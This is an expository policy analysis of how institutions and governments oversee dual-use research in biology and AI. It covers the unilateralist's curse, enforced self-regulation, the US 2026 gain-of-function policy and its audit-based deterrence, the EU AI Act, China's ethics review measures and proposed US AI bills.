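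Suppose half of all dangerous projects are obviously dangerous and no institution approves them, while each institution has a 4% chance of approving each of the others. The average error rate is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 100 institutions approves a dangerous project falls from 87% to 49%, because the mistakes are concentrated on the same projects. For a project whose danger is hard to see, that chance is 98%. If all 100 institutions relied on one AI reviewer that always gave the same answer, the chance of a dangerous project being approved anywhere would be 2%, but every institution would repeat the reviewer's mistakes.

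Consultation between institutions helps more. In one version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues consider a moderately harmful project that each institution has about a 16% chance of approving. If five institutions decide separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. If they vote and respect the majority, the chance falls to about 3%, because at least three would have to make the same mistake. Sharing evidence and reasoning can help too, as it did when another researcher persuaded Connor Leahy not to release his copy of GPT-2.

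Institutions can't always consult one another, however. They may not know who else is working on the same idea, and describing a dangerous discovery to 99 other committees could spread it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an institution in this position should demand a larger expected benefit before it goes ahead, and raise that threshold with the number of others who could do the same. An institution should also ask why nobody else has released something similar, because others may have had the same idea and decided against it.

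The most common objection is that this caution would have stopped a lot of progress. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, acknowledging that important advances have often come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on an internet forum, goes further and argues that a general rule of conformity would hold back progress in most fields. Where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, the post argues that people already understand the harms, so well-meaning individuals who act alone are a minor problem.

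The objection is a good reason not to apply the rule to all research. It is less convincing for dual-use AI, where well-meaning people can overlook the harms, as the drug-discovery researchers did.

A system with many vetoes has the opposite problem. If every project needs approval from five bodies, and each independently refuses 5% of good projects, the system will block about 23% of them. Institutions that respond to the curse by adding layers of review will therefore lose some valuable research.

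Competition further limits what one institution's restraint can achieve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between AI companies. When one company cuts the share of its resources that goes to research from 50% to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, partly because the rivals slow down too. That is 27% of the reduction that a common rule agreed to by all the companies would achieve. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

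### Firms and countries with little review

Some institutions hardly review their work at all. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, draws on discussions with more than 200 experts from companies, universities, governments and international organisations. It found a large gap between the big American AI companies and everyone else. The big companies can hire biologists and chemists to test their models, while small and medium-sized firms, which make up most of the AI industry in Europe, typically have little or nothing to spend on procedures for spotting misuse.

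Representatives of the smaller firms said dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. They asked for checklists, self-assessments and customer screening methods simple enough for a company without a compliance team to manage. These tools would help with obvious cases, but a checklist can't replace someone who understands attackers.

Boulanin and colleagues also heard that large universities often have a board that can advise on misuse, but that researchers usually have to approach it themselves. Junior researchers in particular often publish without consulting it, sometimes even when they are required to. This evidence comes from workshops and roundtables, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it fits what the German committees reported about their own low visibility. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that self-governance won't be enough and that governments need to set minimum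 standards, because a company that takes more care can fall behind less careful competitors.

Differences between countries are larger still, at least in biology. Sharma and colleagues report that fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of DURC. Global BioLabs (2023) found that only one of the 27 countries with laboratories built for the most dangerous pathogens had comprehensive national legislation on dual-use research. GHS Index's *Global preparedness* (2021) scores countries on how well they are prepared for epidemics. The average score was 2.6 out of 100 for dual-use research and a culture of responsible science, and 20.9 for biosafety.

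Even wealthy countries have gaps in their biosecurity guidance. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit office, compared official documents from ten G20 members with American guidance. Canada's general guidance matched all ten American components that GAO looked for. Japan had guidelines for high-risk biological agents but no comparable guidance covering all of them. In the general biosecurity documents of Australia, China and the European Union, GAO found nothing on overseeing dual-use research.

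These figures count laws and official documents, so they can miss voluntary review by institutions. Germany, for example, has more than a hundred committees but no general law on dual-use research. The figures can also make a country look safer than it is, because GAO didn't check whether anyone followed or enforced the rules. GAO also measured countries against American guidance, and a different approach isn't necessarily worse.

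National rules can reduce the unilateralist's curse within a country but not between countries, since the most permissive government may allow what all the others forbid. Other countries can put pressure on that government by restricting cooperation with its laboratories. The new US policy on high-risk life-science research limits collaboration with institutions in countries whose oversight doesn't meet American standards, according to the *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. This gives a foreign virology laboratory a reason to improve if it needs American partners or money, but it puts much less pressure on an AI group that can download a published model and rent its own computers.

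## Self-governance backed by government rules and audits

A government can require institutions to review their own research instead of reviewing every project itself. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite called this enforced self-regulation. They were writing about companies, such as mining firms and drug makers, whose staff would always know more about the work than a visiting inspector.

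In one version of this approach, each company writes safety rules that fit its own operations, and a public agency approves them or sends them back. The company pays for its own compliance team, and the agency mostly checks whether that team is doing its job. If managers overrule the team, the team's head must tell the agency. Breaking an approved rule is illegal.

That duty to report might have changed the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's model, the chair of the university's ethics committee would have had to alert a public authority after learning that the researchers were ignoring the committee's advice.

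Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted regulators to escalate in steps, from persuasion to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence. They expected most companies to respond to persuasion, partly because the companies knew harsher measures could follow. If an agency's only penalty is to close a company down, officials will rarely use it, and managers will soon realise this.

The book acknowledges that the model has drawbacks. An agency has to understand many different sets of rules, small companies may struggle to pay for a compliance team, and officials can become too friendly with the companies they oversee. To address the last problem, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, so that someone besides the regulator could complain.

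### Self-regulation without penalties in the chemical industry

The best-known test of self-regulation without penalties comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association later adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, accidents and other risks. In the programme's early years, the association didn't require outside inspections or expel members that broke the codes.

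Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could follow members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were also more likely to join, possibly because they had more to gain from the programme's good reputation.

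Companies chose whether to join, so members might have done even worse without the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study by comparing similar plants. They found that the programme raised members' toxic air pollution by about 16%, but in a companion study they found that it cut accidents by roughly two-thirds.

A likely explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Members therefore had good reasons to follow the accident codes even if nobody punished violations. Misuse of research is like pollution in that most of the harm falls on people outside the institution. The chemical industry's record therefore suggests that voluntary review will be better at preventing laboratory accidents than misuse.

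King and Lenox could check the companies' promises only because a law already required every plant to report its emissions. Nobody collects comparable figures on dual-use AI research, so an equally ineffective programme in AI could run for years without anyone being able to show that it wasn't working.

### One project under the US policy of July 2026

The policy that the US government issued on 20 July 2026 is a detailed example of enforced self-regulation. It covers biology and works through federal funding. The government won't fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to treatment. After a review, it may still fund a project that merely "could potentially" have such a result.

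Suppose a university virologist wants federal money to study how a livestock virus becomes resistant to a drug. Before applying, the virologist must decide whether the project falls into either class and state the answer in a signed attestation. The application must also name the key staff and any foreign collaborators.

The virologist thinks the project might qualify, so it goes to the university's institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five members. The government encourages universities to include local residents on it. The committee and the virologist write an initial analysis of risks and benefits together. This gives the committee the facts it needs, but it also lets the person who wants the grant help assess the risks.

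Next, a designated university official certifies "under penalty of law" that the application is accurate and truthful. The university must also attest that it evaluated the proposal and that the virologist's statement is correct, so it can't easily blame the virologist if the statement turns out to be false.

If the funding agency is interested, the virologist and the committee prepare a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must include any changes that would keep the experiment from becoming the prohibited kind. The agency then sends everything to a single national review body, which should answer within 90 days where feasible. Its members are officials and specialists in fields including microbiology, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement.

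Intelligence agencies can also share what they know with this body. This partly answers Salloch's objection about secrecy, since they would have to brief only one committee. But the body is less independent than its official name, the "independent third-party review body", suggests. The federal agencies that fund the research also set up the body, and the funding agency makes the decision after receiving its recommendation.

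Once the work starts, the IRE checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the research begins to look like the prohibited kind, the virologist must stop at once and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

If the virologist had instead declared that the project raised no concern, the IRE wouldn't have had to examine it. Agency staff would still read the statement before awarding a grant, and the national body might audit it afterwards. The policy allows, but doesn't require, random audits of up to 25% of these negative attestations a year, so the body could check very few.

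A researcher who breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may treat a researcher's violation as the university's own, so the same penalties can apply to the whole institution. The US government had also threatened to withdraw funding in its 2024 policy, but did not set a maximum period.

The new policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. People who knowingly lie to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss. A private person, such as a student or technician, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. This gives junior researchers a way to act outside the laboratory and a financial reason to do so, though suing their own supervisor would still take a lot of courage.

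NIH has proposed a similar division of labour for laboratory safety. At present, an institution registers its biosafety committee and updates the list of members every year. Under the August 2026 draft (NIH, 2026), an institution would have to submit a written promise to comply and information about its procedures, and NIH would have to approve the promise every four years. The local committee would still review projects, but NIH would have a specific promise to enforce.

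### The gap for computer-only research

Very little of this applies to AI. The 2026 policy covers plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computer work. Unless someone "of concern" takes part, it does not cover the computer work itself, even if that work produces software that designs new agents.

In the hypothetical university project that trained a model to design antidotes to bacterial toxins, the leader could truthfully sign a negative attestation because nobody in the project would handle or alter an agent. The unpublished measurements showing which changes leave a toxin active would get no review under the policy, although they worried the specialist most.

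The 2024 policy had at least offered voluntary guidance on how to review such work. It encouraged institutions to look at computational models that could directly enable someone to design a new toxin or an enhanced pandemic pathogen, weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead, and plan how to share the results and data. In place of this guidance, the 2026 policy promises a government group to monitor how AI and biology develop together, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

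The government has put more effort into a later step, turning a design into a physical molecule. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of an open letter asking Congress to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. On 5 November the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check customers and sequences. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI design tools.

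Checking at this point makes sense because a biological design can't hurt anyone until someone makes it. But AI may be able to design sequences that the screening software misses, and the policy doesn't apply to private buyers without federal money. Screening also does nothing about AI research that could be used for fraud, surveillance or cyberattacks, none of which requires a laboratory.

### Whether the penalty would deter a false statement

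Suppose a researcher knows that a project is dangerous and considers signing a statement that it isn't. Let *a* be the share of statements that officials audit and *d* the chance that an audit exposes a false one. The researcher gains *G* by lying and loses *F* if caught, counting everything the penalty costs. The chance of being caught is *a* × *d*, so lying stops being worthwhile when

F > G / (a × d)

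If officials audit 25% of statements and detect half of the false ones they audit, they catch one false statement in eight (0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125). To deter lying, the penalty must then be more than eight times the gain. The 25% is the policy's maximum and the 50% is a made-up figure, and halving either would double the required penalty.

| Share audited | Chance that an audit exposes a lie | Lies caught | Penalty needed |
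|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 1 in 8 | More than 8 times the gain |
| 25% | 10% | 1 in 40 | More than 40 times the gain |
| 5% | 50% | 1 in 40 | More than 40 times the gain |
| 5% | 10% | 1 in 200 | More than 200 times the gain |

For a $500,000 grant, the penalty in the top row would have to exceed $4 million to deter lying. A five-year ban would cost a researcher who normally wins $500,000 a year in federal money only $2.5 million. Disgrace and penalties under the False Claims Act could make up the difference. The risk also grows with repeated lying, since a researcher who made five false statements would have a 49% chance of being caught at least once.

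The university has much more to lose. If it receives $100 million a year in federal life-science funding, a five-year ban would cost it $500 million. Officials would be reluctant to halt hundreds of unrelated projects because of one false form, as Ayres and Braithwaite would have predicted. But even if they imposed the ban in only one of every hundred cases they caught, the expected cost of a lie would be $625,000, more than the whole grant. Most of the deterrence therefore probably comes from the threat to the university. That threat gives it a strong reason to read its researchers' statements carefully before certifying them, but also a reason to keep quiet about a false statement it discovers later.

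Auditing a quarter of all negative attestations would take a lot of people. If researchers filed 40,000 a year and each audit took ten hours, the review body would need about 60 full-time auditors. With less time per audit, they could do little more than reread the proposal, which a careful liar would have written to look harmless. Auditors of AI research would have one advantage, because they could test a trained model again years later if the laboratory had kept it.

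Penalties don't deter researchers who honestly fail to notice a danger, because they believe their statements are true and expect no penalty. Suppose researchers wrongly declare ten dangerous projects safe, two because they are lying and eight because they missed the problem. A penalty large enough to stop every lie would still leave eight dangerous projects declared safe. If audits exposed errors at the same rate as lies, they would find one of those eight.

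The 2026 policy allows officials to punish a failure to "recognize and report" dangerous research that nobody anticipated. This will make some researchers look harder for danger, and the policy also requires institutions to train them every year. But the threat of punishment won't help a biologist know what a terrorist lacks. It may also lead researchers to report every doubtful project, which would overwhelm the committees, or to avoid whole subjects.

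### Slow implementation and complaints of vagueness

The government gave itself until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to set up the national review body and until 17 November 2026 (120 days) to issue guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 (180 days) to set up their committees and procedures. At the end of July, UCLA (2026) told its researchers that they didn't need to do anything yet.

In mid-November, Harvard Medical School still classed the policy as a future change in *Immediate*, its running list of regulatory changes, and advised institutions to watch for guidance. The list's newest entry dates from the day before the guidance was due, so it doesn't show whether NIH met the deadline. The projects that NIH suspended in 2025 were still waiting for the new procedures. Nobody knows yet how well the attestations or audits work, because institutions haven't been able to use the full system.

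Scientists complained about the wording as soon as the policy came out. ASM (2026), the microbiologists' society, called the definitions broad, the penalty high and the line between prohibited and reviewable research ambiguous. The last complaint is well founded. A project with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is prohibited, while one that "could potentially" lead to it is reviewable, and the policy gives no probability or worked example to separate them. If the virologist's study of drug resistance is classed as prohibited, it can't receive federal money.

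Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, found similar doubts among people who favour regulation. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for tighter control of this research, said that agencies could end up applying the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism is more damaging than a complaint from a scientist whose own grant is at stake, because he supports regulation. He had also been cautious in 2025, when several experts found the executive order behind the policy vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

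Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thought the government intended to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally. The US government denies any intention to impede basic or applied research. But the effect on research depends less on the government's intentions than on how cautious university lawyers interpret the definitions. A lawyer who sees a vague rule and a possible five-year ban will probably advise against a borderline project, and there will be no record of the experiments that researchers decide not to propose.

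So far, though, the chilling effect is a prediction, and researchers have an interest in predicting it. Officials could test it by counting applications in the affected fields before and after the rules take effect and comparing the change with that in similar fields outside the policy. Clear examples in the agencies' guidance could also settle many borderline cases before anyone consults a lawyer.

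### How Europe and China treat AI research

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it mostly applies after research ends. It exempts models built and used only for research, and it exempts research and testing on any system before a developer puts it on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university laboratory can therefore train a model that predicts toxicity, study it and write a paper about it without any duty under the Act to consider misuse.

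Companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market have much heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This roughly matches the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described, since the company does most of the testing and a public authority can check that work.

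The computing threshold applies to general-purpose models from the largest companies. The drug-discovery experiment used a small, specialised system, so the Act's rules for the largest models wouldn't have covered it. The research exemption protects academic freedom and spares universities a lot of paperwork, but it leaves early review to institutions that may not do any.

China's science ministry and nine other bodies issued trial measures on science and technology ethics that took effect in December 2023. The measures require universities, institutes and companies that work in life science, medicine or AI to set up an ethics review committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including people from outside the institution, and must approve a project before the work begins.

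For a short list of riskier research, approval by the institution's own committee isn't enough. The institution must then ask the local or sector authority to arrange a second review by outside experts. The list covers some work on human embryos and brain implants, along with three kinds of AI research:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
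- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

Institutions must recheck listed projects at least every six months, and the authorities can punish violations. A local committee that knows the work reviews each project first, and experts with no stake in the institution then check the committee's judgement. The arrangement could have caught the Zurich experiment, which used an AI system to try to change people's opinions. It would be less likely to catch a model that designs toxins, because AI for chemical or biological weapons isn't on the list.

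The item on public opinion also shows how a government can use research review for its own ends. A tool that mobilises opinion might spread lies, but it might also help citizens organise a protest, so a state that restricts political speech has an interest in seeing such research before anyone else does.

### Proposed rules in the United States

The United States has no general law of either kind for AI. The Congressional Research Service describes three Senate bills on AI and biology. S. 4069 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal technical standards agency, define what makes biological data ready for AI. S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools, and includes provisions to guard against the use of AI to develop chemical or biological threats. S. 4363 would have the government's next biodefence threat assessment examine the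 risks of engineering biology and how to modernise the rules. The bills would produce useful standards and information but, as the Research Service describes them, wouldn't require a university or company to review its AI research for misuse.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a more forceful proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of the most advanced models would have to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme, and could not release them without taking part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. This is closer to government enforcement than to the mixed model, because federal officials would run the tests. Like the EU's rules, the Act would apply to a few very large models and would not cover most university research.

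Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic published its own proposal in June 2026. It would require frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. A company that asks for regulation may want to bind its competitors or avoid stricter rules. But by making the proposal, Anthropic also admits that a frontier safety framework is more believable when someone outside the company can enforce it.

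California already backs self-governance with government rules to some extent. Its 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company still chooses most of what goes into the framework, so it can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. In Ayres and Braithwaite's version, an agency could send back a framework that promised too little.

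### The case against government enforcement

Opponents of government enforcement argue that officials are too slow, know too little and tend to overreach. Wolinetz (2024), a former senior NIH official, told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as fast as science, so oversight needs to be flexible. American biosecurity policy supports this argument. The government issued rules in May 2024 and gave institutions a year to prepare. President Trump ordered a review the day before the rules were due to take effect, and the replacement took more than 14 months. Institutions will have spent over two and a half years preparing for rules that keep changing, while AI companies have released several generations of models.

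How much slow rulemaking matters depends on what the rules specify. As in the German debate, a law that requires a procedure, such as testing models and reporting serious findings, will last longer than one that lists dangerous techniques. Governments can also act faster when the task is well defined. The White House issued its DNA screening policy about five months after the open letter, and NIH published guidance eight days later. This was easier because DNA suppliers had already agreed on a common screening method, which is one reason to let an industry work out the details first.

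The expertise argument for self-governance is strongest when officials have to judge a particular technique. Few government reviewers will understand a new training method as well as the laboratory that invented it, and AI companies can pay more to hire those who do. In the mixed model, officials can leave much of that judgement to the institution and check matters such as whether its reviewers were independent, whether it ran the tests it promised and whether it ignored the results. An auditor with modest technical knowledge can do much of this checking.

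Auditors who check only the paperwork could miss a worthless review, because an institution can keep perfect records of one. They would need to run some of the tests themselves, or have outside experts reread a sample of approved projects, as China does for its listed research. This takes scarce expertise, though much less than reviewing every project would.

Government reviewers can also be as secretive as a university committee. Researchers quoted in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) described the federal review at the time as slow, opaque and restrictive. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the health department told other federal officials how many high-risk pathogen projects it supported and how it reduced the risks, but didn't share this more widely. GAO asked the department in 2023 to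 explain who conducts its reviews and how they apply the criteria, but the department hadn't done so by December 2025. The new national body must publish its recommendations every year and name its members, which would be a clear improvement if it happens.

Overreach is the hardest of these objections to answer, because a public authority that can stop dangerous research can also stop research by mistake or for bad reasons. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said the country should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. Wrongly stopping such research can also lead to deaths, although the victims are harder to identify than those of an accident or an attack.

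Supporters of stronger rules reply that institutions have had a long time to show they could manage without such rules. Lipsitch and two colleagues argued in 2024 that existing US restrictions were "insufficient to ensure safety and security", according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and they welcomed the concrete rules in that year's policy. This argument justifies government involvement in research that could start an epidemic, but it is a weaker reason for a vague ban, because a government can require outside review without prohibiting a whole class of work in advance.

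Legislators can also limit overreach by defining the harm narrowly, setting deadlines for officials as well as researchers, and allowing appeals to people who didn't make the original decision. The 2026 policy sets a 90-day target for the national review but describes no appeal. If reviewers decide that a virologist's project poses a "substantial risk", the virologist can revise it, look for private money or give it up.
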